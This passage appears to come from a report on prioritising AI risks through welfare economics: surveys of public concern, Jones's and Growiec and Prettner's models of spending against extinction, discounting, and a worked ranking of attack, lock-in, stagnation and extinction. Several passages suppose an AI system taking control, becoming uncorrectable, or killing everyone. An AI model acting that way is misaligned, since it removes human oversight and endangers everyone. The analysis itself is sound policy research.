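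The average rank of 5.3 for extinction also describes few individuals. Its standard deviation was 2.7, whereas ranks assigned at random would have a standard deviation of 2.3. Answers can be that spread out only if many people rank extinction near the top and many others rank it near the bottom. This fits a population made up of different types of people better than one in which everyone is moderately concerned.

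The low average rank is not evidence that people discount later generations heavily, because the expected death toll is large even among people alive today. A 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. If those deaths came 50 years from now and respondents discounted them at 3% a year, they would still be equivalent to about 90 million deaths today. Some people may rank extinction low because they doubt that spending more would help. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but they did not ask by how much, and a fund would need that figure to compare programmes.

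The required probability of 30% is also too unstable to use in a model. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered how likely a disaster that would kill a city of a million people would have to be to become the highest priority. Their median required probability for extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. Yet the two groups gave extinction almost exactly the same priority when they compared it directly with healthcare, education and other issues.

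In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by losses left both the required probability and the priority of extinction essentially unchanged, but lowered the median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues think that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and so depend little on the probabilities they state. Another possibility is that people's priorities depend on duties to those already in need, which the researchers did not measure in detail.

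Extinction was a single category in these surveys, with AI as one of several possible causes. Coleman and colleagues collected the answers between July 2022 and March 2024, and public estimates of the risk may have changed since then.

### Present and future harms from AI

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased systems, than about existential ones, and headlines about existential risk did not distract them from the immediate harms.

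Their greater concern about immediate harms does not imply a positive δ, because they may think existential harms are unlikely. Existential harms also aren't necessarily distant. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within five years has an urgent reason to prevent it, even without concern for later generations. People worried about biased systems may also be thinking of institutions that will treat people unfairly for decades.

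The lack of a distraction effect is encouraging for those who want the public to take both kinds of harm seriously, and it agrees with Law and colleagues' finding that concern for present and future people can rise together. But the fund cannot spend the same money on both programmes. Participants who worry more about extinction after reading a headline, and no less about bias, have not shown how much protection against bias they would give up to make extinction less likely.

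## Economic models of spending on AI risk

Economists who estimate what protection against AI is worth usually start from what people already pay to lower their own risk of dying. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, meaning they will spend up to $100 for each of 100,000 people to prevent one expected death among them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to the possibility that AI kills everyone. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even for people who place no value on future generations.

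### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

In Jones's model, a representative person has an income of y and spends x of it on lowering the risk of extinction. The risk arises only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × B × V.

Here p(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the welfare of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and B is the discount factor for the wait. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much welfare today as it adds by making survival more likely. Jones rearranges this condition into

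spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a value of $10 million is about 180, because it is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, optimal spending is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of annual consumption.

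A fuller calculation has to specify how much spending can lower the risk. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% with no spending, 0.75% after spending a year's GDP, and 0.5% with unlimited spending. With η at 2 and a discount rate on welfare of about 1% a year, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

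| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In the last row, the future generation is as large as the present population, and each life in it is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

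If the risk is only 0.1%, the best share is zero, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, and the best share averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of them. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and reduced the proportion of simulations with a best share of zero to 15%. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which inputs are right, so these averages are not quite recommendations. Jones's public advice is more modest. He recommends at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), and in slides from August 2025 he called $100 billion "straightforward to justify".

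The discount rate has little effect when only present people count. With the value of a life held at $10 million, raising the discount rate on welfare from 1% to 3% lowers the baseline share of GDP spent on reducing AI risk in Jones's formula from 15.8% to about 13.6%, because the discounting covers only ten years.

The discount rate matters much more when future generations are included. If equally large generations follow each other every 25 years without end, a rate of 3% a year makes all of them together count for 0.91 of a generation, close to the single one that Jones allows for. At 0.5%, they count for 7.5 generations. With his other inputs unchanged, the best share of GDP to spend on AI risk is about 29% at the 3% rate and 47% at the 0.5% rate.

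### Asteroids, ambiguity and catastrophes without deaths

The value of a statistical life comes from decisions about risks such as car accidents, where most people survive regardless of government policy. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones has to treat extinction as the sum of everyone's separate deaths. She compares his result with spending on asteroids, which can also threaten everyone. By her rough estimate, the United States paid about $3 billion to halve the asteroid risk, which lowered each American's risk of dying over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved at $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same calculation.

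Chevalier offers several explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or may find it hard to judge whether spending matches a tiny probability. Governments may also hope that other countries will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everybody. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so indifference is probably not the main reason. Her comparison is better evidence about what governments will do than about what they should do. It also suggests that AI safety could be harder to fund than asteroid defence, because a country that restrains its AI industry lets others move ahead, and poorer countries have more to gain from fast growth.

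Another discussant, Lashkari (2025), asks in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* about catastrophes that don't end in death, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of economic and political power. This is the most important objection for lock-in, because a method that counts only deaths gives no weight to a regime that keeps everyone alive but miserable. An analyst could add an estimate of how much of the value of each life such a regime would destroy, but couldn't infer that number from decisions about road safety.

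Lashkari also asks whether society should be averse to ambiguity, meaning that it judges each policy by the worst probabilities it considers plausible. This aversion can lead to less spending, even though it sounds like a reason to spend more. If it is plausible that the risk is high and that money does nothing to lower it, then that is the worst case for every budget, and a planner who looks only at the worst case would spend nothing.

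He also objects that many proposals for making AI safer would slow its development, so their cost includes lost growth, which Jones's spending model leaves out.

### Trading growth against extinction

An earlier model by Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), includes that cost. Jones assumes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as 1% of the value of a year of life is less than 10% of a year's consumption. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. In the United States, a year of life is now worth $250,000, about six times annual consumption of $40,000.

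How soon society reaches that point depends on η. With η at 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, so society would use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, it would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all with either value of η. The discount rate has no effect in this version, because the growth and the danger both come immediately and affect the same future.

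In Jones's second version, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once. AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk a planner should accept.

| η | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and longer lives |
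|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With η at 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit, and people with average American consumption are already fairly close to it. Even infinite consumption therefore justifies only a small gamble. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because a person who lives twice as long can enjoy twice as many good years.

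The discount rate on total welfare in this model is 1% plus the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so a constant yearly amount of welfare that continues forever is worth 67 times that amount today instead of 50 times. For that improvement alone, the planner would accept a risk of up to 25% (1 − 50 ÷ 67).

A lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the rate from 1% to −0.45%; it can be negative because the birth rate has already been subtracted from it. With infinite consumption and η at 2, this reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

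That last figure depends on letting the population grow. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean more people at every later date. He also considers a case with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. But if the Earth can support only a certain number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and total welfare in any later year would stay about the same. People alive today would still gain, but a planner who gives equal weight to all later years would have little reason to risk extinction for longer lives.

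Jones's planner must also choose between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. An extension for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for a pause to work on safety and for growth without advanced AI, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Jones's own figures show how a pause can weaken that case. With η at 2 and a 4% risk, adopting immediately is slightly better than never adopting. If a ten-year pause would lower the risk to 1%, pausing first would improve on never adopting by nearly three times as much.

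### Curvature and the price of avoiding doom

Jones treats the danger as a single event. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also considers an AI system that takes control with good aims and becomes dangerous later. In their model, doom requires that advanced AI arrives, that it takes over, and that its aims either are wrong from the start or go wrong later because nobody can correct them. If each of these four steps has a probability of 50%, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 for the first route plus 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 for the second, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner use these numbers only as an illustration, because nobody has asked experts to estimate the separate steps.

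Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a planner would accept for faster growth. Their welfare formula assigns a value of zero to both death and life at the subsistence level. They try discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year and values of η from 0.7 to 2. To see how the discount rate and η interact, suppose consumption starts at 20 times subsistence and grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. A takeover either raises growth to 20% a year or kills everyone immediately. The starting level is invented, and the 20% is the lower end of the historical growth in computing power that they cite. Their formula then gives these limits on the acceptable risk.

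| Discount rate on welfare | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88.6% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 63.0% | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 52.2% | 12.5% | 2.7% |

A lower discount rate makes the planner accept more extinction risk in the first column and less in the last. With η at 1, welfare keeps rising with consumption, so a patient planner takes more risk for the chance of enormous wealth in the distant future. With η at 2, welfare in this formula is already 0.95 and can never exceed 1. Growth can therefore add only about 5% to welfare, however long the future lasts, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

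With the same inputs and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 9% of consumption in every future year to remove a 1% risk of immediate doom if η is 1, 29% if η is 1.5 and 60% if η is 2. The 60% figure is less extreme than it looks, because an economy growing by 20% a year makes up for a cut of that size in less than five years. With η at 1, the share of consumption given up falls from 64% at a discount rate of 0.2% to 7% at a rate of 5%.

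These numbers agree with the paper's main conclusions. Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction and might forgo advanced AI if the risk can't be removed. The gains from growth can outweigh a substantial risk only if welfare has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

Discounting can lead a planner to accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth, if the extinction is delayed long enough. With η at 1 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would prefer 20% growth followed by certain extinction after 33 years to ordinary growth forever. With η at 2, the delay would have to be about 123 years. At a discount rate of 0.2%, it would have to be roughly 2,700 years. Without discounting, no delay would be long enough.

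Growiec and Prettner warn that they use one number, η, for both people's dislike of uneven consumption and humanity's attitude to extinction, although nobody knows how closely the two are related. The survey evidence on η supports this worry. They also doubt that a benevolent planner will make the decision. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies may be far more willing to gamble than most people, which is one reason Growiec and Prettner include the lower values of η.

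### Does a higher risk weaken the case for preventing it?

*The Paradox of Doom*, also by Growiec and Prettner, argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so gives them less reason to prevent it. People can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, who will benefit from today's investments. They can't offset human extinction this way, so its probability has to enter the discount rate.

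Suppose welfare is constant, δ is 0.5% and the risk of extinction is m a year. The expected value of the future is then 1 ÷ (δ + m) years of current welfare. Raising m from 0.1% to 2% lowers this value from 167 years to 40, so there is much less left to protect. But a safety programme reduces m itself. The following table shows the value of different permanent reductions, in years of current welfare.

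| Yearly risk | Value of the future | Cut by 0.05 points | Halve the risk | Remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 167 | 15 | 15 | 33 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 5 | 33 | 100 |
| 2% | 40 | 1 | 27 | 160 |

The paradox that prevention is worth less when the risk is higher holds at every level of risk for the small fixed cut, which is worth almost nothing when the remaining risk is high. For halving the risk, the paradox holds only when the risk is above about 0.7% a year. It doesn't hold for removing the risk altogether, which becomes more valuable as the risk grows.

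An official can create the paradox by failing to update the discount rate when a risk is removed. At a risk of 2%, the combined discount rate is 2.5%. Removing the risk avoids an expected loss of 2% of 40 years of welfare, or 0.8 years, in every year that follows. Discounted at the old rate of 2.5%, these savings add up to 32 years of welfare. The true gain is 160 years, because the rate falls to 0.5% once the risk is gone.

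The paradox is more plausible as a description of behaviour, since people who expect the world to end soon may well save less and take less interest in projects with distant benefits. But they would not necessarily refuse to pay for a programme that removed the danger quickly. In Jones's spending model, where the danger comes only once, doubling the danger raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP.

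### Whether the danger will pass

The philosopher David Thorstad reached a related conclusion without discounting, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century of human life has the same value and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1 ÷ r centuries in total, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r ÷ 2, so it is worth (r ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ r), or half a century, whatever the value of r. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 1%, and even removing this century's risk is worth only one century.

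People who think extinction is likely often argue that the danger makes preventing it overwhelmingly important. In Thorstad's model, if they also expect high risk in later centuries, that undermines their argument, because surviving this century is worth less if humanity then faces more danger in the next.

The main reply is that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century leads to an expected 1,000 more, so halving this century's risk adds 100 expected centuries. If the 20% risk instead lasts for ten centuries before falling to 0.1%, halving the first century's risk adds only about 14.

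One argument that the risk will fall comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose models of growth and existential risk appear in both Jones papers. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they can afford to spend more on safety, so faster growth might shorten the dangerous period. But Growiec and Prettner note that this works only if people stay in control and recognise the danger. An AI system with fixed aims might let the risk rise along with consumption. Others hope that space settlements would protect humanity from any single disaster, or that well-designed AI would prevent later ones. Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments establish a fall as fast and as deep as the reply requires.

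However, a planner doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. If there is a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, halving this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 10 centuries. As in Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates, the most favourable case dominates the average. Critics can fairly object that the answer depends almost entirely on one guessed probability.

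The dispute over whether the danger will pass or stay matters only to people who use a low discount rate (δ). With δ at 1% a year, halving a 20% risk is worth a similar amount either way, 0.16 centuries if the danger passes and 0.14 if it stays.

### What a government can ask of its citizens

Giving full weight to future generations can imply enormous spending. In Jones's formula, doing so for a thousand generations raises the best share of GDP to spend on AI risk to about 83%. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that results like this make the argument from future generations unsuitable as a guide for democratic governments, which can't impose extreme costs on the people they represent.

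Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and argue that it already justifies far more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. For example, if a programme lowers the risk of death for 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.4 trillion. They would also let governments spend a modest amount on future generations because many citizens care about them, just as governments pay for other things their citizens value.

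This argument is strong when a disaster could kill people alive today. A voter can support the programme without accepting any theory about unborn generations, and the government doesn't have to settle the value of δ. The argument is much weaker for a lock-in that begins in 50 years and lasts for centuries. Most present adults would be dead by then, so almost all the victims would be people whose welfare counts in the calculation only to the extent that people alive today care about them. Limiting governments to ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore affects which risks they address as well as how much they spend.

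Some politicians already make the case from self-interest. In *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021), a book for general readers, the economist and Australian Labor politician Andrew Leigh compared the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century with the much smaller chance of dying in a car crash. The comparison is effective but slightly unfair, because most readers won't live another hundred years. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, someone with 40 years left faces a risk of about 7%. Ord's estimate also includes catastrophes that people survive, such as permanent tyranny.

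### People weighted by date, or left out

Jones's baseline gives future people no weight. His version with altruism weights them by how many are counted, and the growth models discount welfare at a yearly rate. Beyond the effect of η on consumption, none of these calculations gives extra weight to a later generation for having low welfare.

The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* comes closest to using a distributional rule. It includes a formula in which the AI system's objective depends only on the worst-off person alive at each moment, and a more general one with an adjustable aversion to inequality. But both apply only among people alive at the same time, and both discount by date, so the worst-off person a century from now counts for less than the worst-off person today, however badly off the later person is. The welfare comparisons also use humanity's consumption as a whole,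 so they don't test what either rule would recommend.

Other recent work follows the usual approach. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) measures welfare by the expected logarithm of consumption, which sets η at 1. In its numerical example, a little more AI capacity brings a social benefit of 0.141 at a cost of 0.200, so companies build too much. The paper treats higher wages as a simple transfer from owners to workers, and the loss comes from the additional diversion of AI that higher wages cause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites further models of how fast AI should advance, including one on risk ceilings. A ceiling can express a rule that puts survival first, but it gives no special protection to generations that survive but are badly off.

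A modeller could add such protection with existing mathematics by keeping Jones's spending formula and replacing the welfare of future generations with a prioritarian or rank-discounted score. Describing the futures in enough detail for the rule to matter is harder. Most of these models contain only two kinds of future, one in which people get richer and one in which everyone is dead, and neither includes a later generation that is worse off than the present one.

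## A worked ranking of four AI risks

Those models leave out the possibility that a later generation is worse off than the present one, but an invented example can include it. Suppose there are 41 generations of equal size, numbered 0 to 40, each lasting 25 years. The present generation, number 0, has a welfare of 10, and every later one has 20 if nothing goes wrong. Everyone within a generation is equally well off. A fund can spend its money on reducing the risk of one of four harms. The same sum lowers the probability of each by the same amount, so the fund should start with the harm that would destroy the most value.

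An AI-aided attack lowers the present generation's welfare from 10 to 7 and does no lasting damage. The other three harms begin in generation 4, a century from now, and last for the rest of the period. Lock-in leaves each of these generations at 5, half of today's level, while stagnation leaves each at 10, the same as today. Extinction leaves no generations, and for now each missing one counts as zero.

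Each figure in this table is the score without the harm minus the score with it. Figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Rule | Attack | Lock-in | Stagnation | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare, undiscounted | 3 | 555 | 370 | 740 |
| Sum of welfare, discounted at 0.1% a year | 3 | 332 | 221 | 442 |
| Sum of welfare, discounted at 3% a year | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
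| Rank-discounting, factor 0.478, critical level zero | 3.0 | 18.7 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Sum of square roots, undiscounted | 0.5 | 83 | 48 | 165 |
| Average of square roots | 0.01 | 2.02 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Maximin | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total shortfall below 8 | 1 | 111 | 0 | 0 |

Lock-in ranks first in four rows, extinction in three and the attack in one. A survival-first rule also puts extinction first, but needs a second rule to order the other three. Taking square roots gives the worse off about as much priority as Layard and Oparina found in their British survey.

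### Two of the calculations

Take extinction at 3% a year. A benefit one generation away has a factor of 1 ÷ 1.03²⁵ = 0.4776, so generation 4 has a weight of 0.4776⁴ = 0.052. Each later weight is 0.4776 times the one before, and together they add up to

0.052 ÷ (1 − 0.4776) = 0.0996.

Extinction removes 20 units from each of these generations, so the loss is 20 × 0.0996 = 2.0. The shortcut includes generations after the fortieth, but their weights are too small to affect the result. Generations 4, 5 and 6 account for 89% of the loss, so at this discount rate the loss is nearly the same whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another two centuries or another nine.

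For lock-in under rank-discounting, the analyst first sorts the generations from worst off to best off. Without the harm, the list is one 10 followed by forty 20s. The first position has a weight of 1, and the other forty have a total weight of 0.4776 ÷ 0.5224 = 0.914. The score is therefore

10 + 20 × 0.914 = 28.3.

With lock-in, the list starts with thirty-seven 5s, followed by the present generation at 10 and then the three generations at 20 that lived before the lock-in. The 5s have a combined weight of 1.914 and score 5 × 1.914 = 9.6. The other four generations have weights of about a trillionth or less. The loss is 28.3 − 9.6 = 18.7.

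More than half of that loss would remain if the lock-in lasted only one generation, because the worst-off generation has over half the total weight. One generation at 5 lowers the rank-discounted value by 9.8 units. In the undiscounted sum, the loss is 15 of the 555 units, less than 3%. With a factor as low as 0.478, rank-discounting is therefore very sensitive to how bad the worst period is and quite insensitive to how long it lasts.

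Extinction is a third worse than lock-in in the plain sum but twice as bad in the sum of square roots, even though taking square roots is meant to give priority to people who are badly off. This happens because the formula scores a missing generation at zero, the lowest possible score, and so treats people who never exist like the worst-off people possible. Averaging the square roots instead of summing them removes this effect and drops extinction to third place.

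### Which harms a discount rate can reorder

Raising the discount rate on welfare moves the attack up the list one place at a time.

| Yearly discount rate on welfare | Order, worst harm first |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1% | Extinction, lock-in, stagnation, attack |
| 2.1% to 2.4% | Extinction, lock-in, attack, stagnation |
| 2.4% to 2.7% | Extinction, attack, lock-in, stagnation |
| Above 2.7% | Attack, extinction, lock-in, stagnation |

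Extinction ranks above lock-in, and lock-in above stagnation, at every discount rate. These harms remove 20, 15 and 10 units respectively from each of the same 37 generations. Discounting multiplies all three figures by the same sum of weights, so it reduces the total losses without changing their ratios.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, finds a similar cancellation without discounting welfare. He compares raising welfare by a fixed amount at every future date with raising it by a certain percentage at every date. The length of humanity's future, perhaps the largest unknown in such questions, multiplies both improvements and so drops out of the comparison. The fixed amount is better if it is a larger share of average future welfare than the percentage. Similarly, someone choosing between the programmes against extinction and lock-in can ignore the dispute over δ if the two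 harms would begin and end at the same times.

A distributional rule can change the order of harms with the same timing, since rank-discounting, maximin, the average and the shortfall rule all put lock-in above extinction. But any rule that counts a loss to some generation as a loss must put lock-in above stagnation, because people under lock-in are worse off than people under stagnation from generation 4 onward and no better off before that. The rules differ in where they place extinction and in how far they move the attack up because it hurts a generation that is already poorer than its successors.

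People defend rates both above and below 2.7%. The attack ranks first at 3.9%, the rate implied by the Maryland answers about a 100-year horizon. At the economists' median δ of 0.5%, extinction ranks first with a loss of 103, followed by lock-in at 77, stagnation at 51 and the attack at 3.

Official discount rates need more care because they apply to consumption, while the numbers in the example measure welfare. Only half a percentage point of the new British headline rate of 3% is pure time preference. An official who applied the full 3% directly to the table would put the attack first, because that rate is just above the break-even of 2.7%.

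Britain's treatment of health shows how to make the conversion. The guidance that Freeman and Groom reviewed discounts health at a separate rate of 1.5%, on the argument that a year of healthy life does not lose value as people get richer. They recommend abolishing that rate and having departments convert health benefits into money, let the monetary value of health grow by perhaps 2% a year, and then discount at the ordinary rate. Growth of 2% offsets most of a 3% discount, so the health benefit loses only about 1% of its value a year. If an official treated welfare in the example this way, the losses would be 34 for extinction, 25 for lock-in, 17 for stagnation and 3 for the attack. The attack falls from first place to last, although the official still discounts consumption at 3%.

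Applying the Treasury's 125-year cut-off would leave only generation 4 in the sum. At a 3% discount rate on welfare, about half the loss from extinction would still be counted. At 0.1%, only 18 of the 442 units would be. The cut-off would therefore remove most of the difference between the results at low and high discount rates.

### When the harms begin

The example gives the attack a head start of a century. If lock-in, stagnation and extinction begin sooner, the ranking at 3% changes completely.

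| Harms begin in | Lock-in | Stagnation | Extinction | Rate at which extinction and the attack tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 13.7 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 8.5% |
| 50 years | 6.6 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 4.7% |
| 75 years | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.4% |
| 100 years | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7% |

The loss from the attack is still 3.0 units. If the other harms begin in generation 1, the attack ranks last at a discount rate of 3%, as it does at 0.1%. Even discounting welfare at 7.4% a year, the rate implied by the Maryland answers about 25 years, puts extinction ahead of the attack, with a loss of 4 units compared with 3.

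Under rank-discounting, the earlier start leaves the losses from lock-in and stagnation at 18.7 and 9.1, because the rule ignores dates and dozens of generations were already at the lower level. The loss from extinction rises from 2.0 to 18.3, because three good generations that would have lived before the catastrophe now don't exist. Under this rule, those three had most of the weight that didn't go to the present generation.

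Forecasts of AI progress help to choose between the rows, although they give dates for capabilities, not harms. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI systems will probably be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. As recently as April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

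The latest change is mainly due to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

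Others expect slower progress, though they disagree about how much slower. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the fast forecasts rest on benchmarks that do not resemble real work. He calculates that AI systems inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and those inside Google on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths more than 30 times as long.

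The definition of the milestone explains part of the spread. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and experienced forecasters uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050.

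Past accuracy gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress. Most forecasters had expected less progress than occurred, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, had expected the least. Heads of AI companies had expected slightly more progress than occurred. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and people who were right about benchmarks may still be wrong about when AI could overthrow a government.

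The gap between 2027 and 2050 matters less for this ranking than it does for a company or a regulator. The example's present generation lasts until about 2051, so even the slow date falls within it. At 3%, extinction outranks the attack if it begins within about 86 years, lock-in if it begins within about 76, and stagnation within about 63. Extinction could therefore begin up to 84 years after AGI arrives and still come first if AGI arrives in 2028, or up to 62 years after if it arrives in 2050. Someone who discounts welfare at 3% would rank the attack first only if they believed that a very long time would pass between AGI's arrival and the harm.

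That belief is more reasonable for some harms than for others. A hostile AI system might kill everyone soon after it gained the means to do so. A society could take several generations to hand its decisions to AI systems so completely that nobody can take them back. Stagnation also has the shortest limit. At a 3% discount rate, someone who accepts a date of 2050 and a delay of 50 years would rank extinction and lock-in above the attack and stagnation below it.

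The most alarming forecasts place the harm within the present generation's lifetime. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. Suppose extinction comes ten years from now, cutting short the lives of the present generation as well as preventing later generations. If welfare falls in proportion to the years lost, the present generation drops from 10 to 4. This loss of 6 units alone is twice the loss from the attack, so extinction ranks higher whatever discount factor the fund applies to later generations. The ranking under maximin also changes, because extinction now leaves the worst-off generation at 4, a loss of 6 units, compared with a loss of 5 from lock-in.

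### What a pause would cost

Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that developers should pause or slow frontier AI development. But in the example, a pause would also delay the progress that makes later generations better off.

Ord's framework can be used to calculate the loss from a delay. It represents humanity's welfare as a curve over time and the value of the future as the area under the curve. A delay shifts the whole curve to the right. If something outside human control, such as the ageing of the sun, fixes the end date, the loss is the length of the delay multiplied by the difference between final and present welfare. In the example, a one-year pause adds a year at the present generation's level and removes a year at the higher level, which reduces the total by (20 − 10) ÷ 25 = 0.4 units.

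Without discounting, extinction from generation 4 onward is a loss of 740 units, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the loss from the pause is 0.19 units and the loss from extinction is only 2.0, so the pause has to lower the chance by nearly 10 percentage points. If extinction would come in 25 years, a reduction of one percentage point is enough at the same discount rate.

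The value of a pause depends on whether humanity's end date is fixed. If humanity instead brings about its own end through a technology that it will invent at a certain stage, Ord shows that advancing progress also brings the end forward, and the only effect is to skip some time at the present level of welfare. A one-year pause then adds 0.4 units instead of subtracting 0.4, as it does when the end date is fixed. Neither case quite fits AI, because the danger at each stage also depends on what people do with the extra time.

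### Probability and cost

Real programmes differ in how much probability they remove for the same money. Defences against an attack, for example, may be much better understood than defences against lock-in. A programme's value is the probability it removes multiplied by the loss, so the comparison depends on how many times more probability the same money removes from the attack than from another harm. This table gives the ratio at which the attack ties with each of the other harms, assuming those harms begin in generation 4.

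| Rule | Lock-in | Stagnation | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare at 3% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sum of welfare at 0.1% | 111 | 74 | 147 |
| Rank-discounting | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Sum of square roots | 160 | 94 | 320 |

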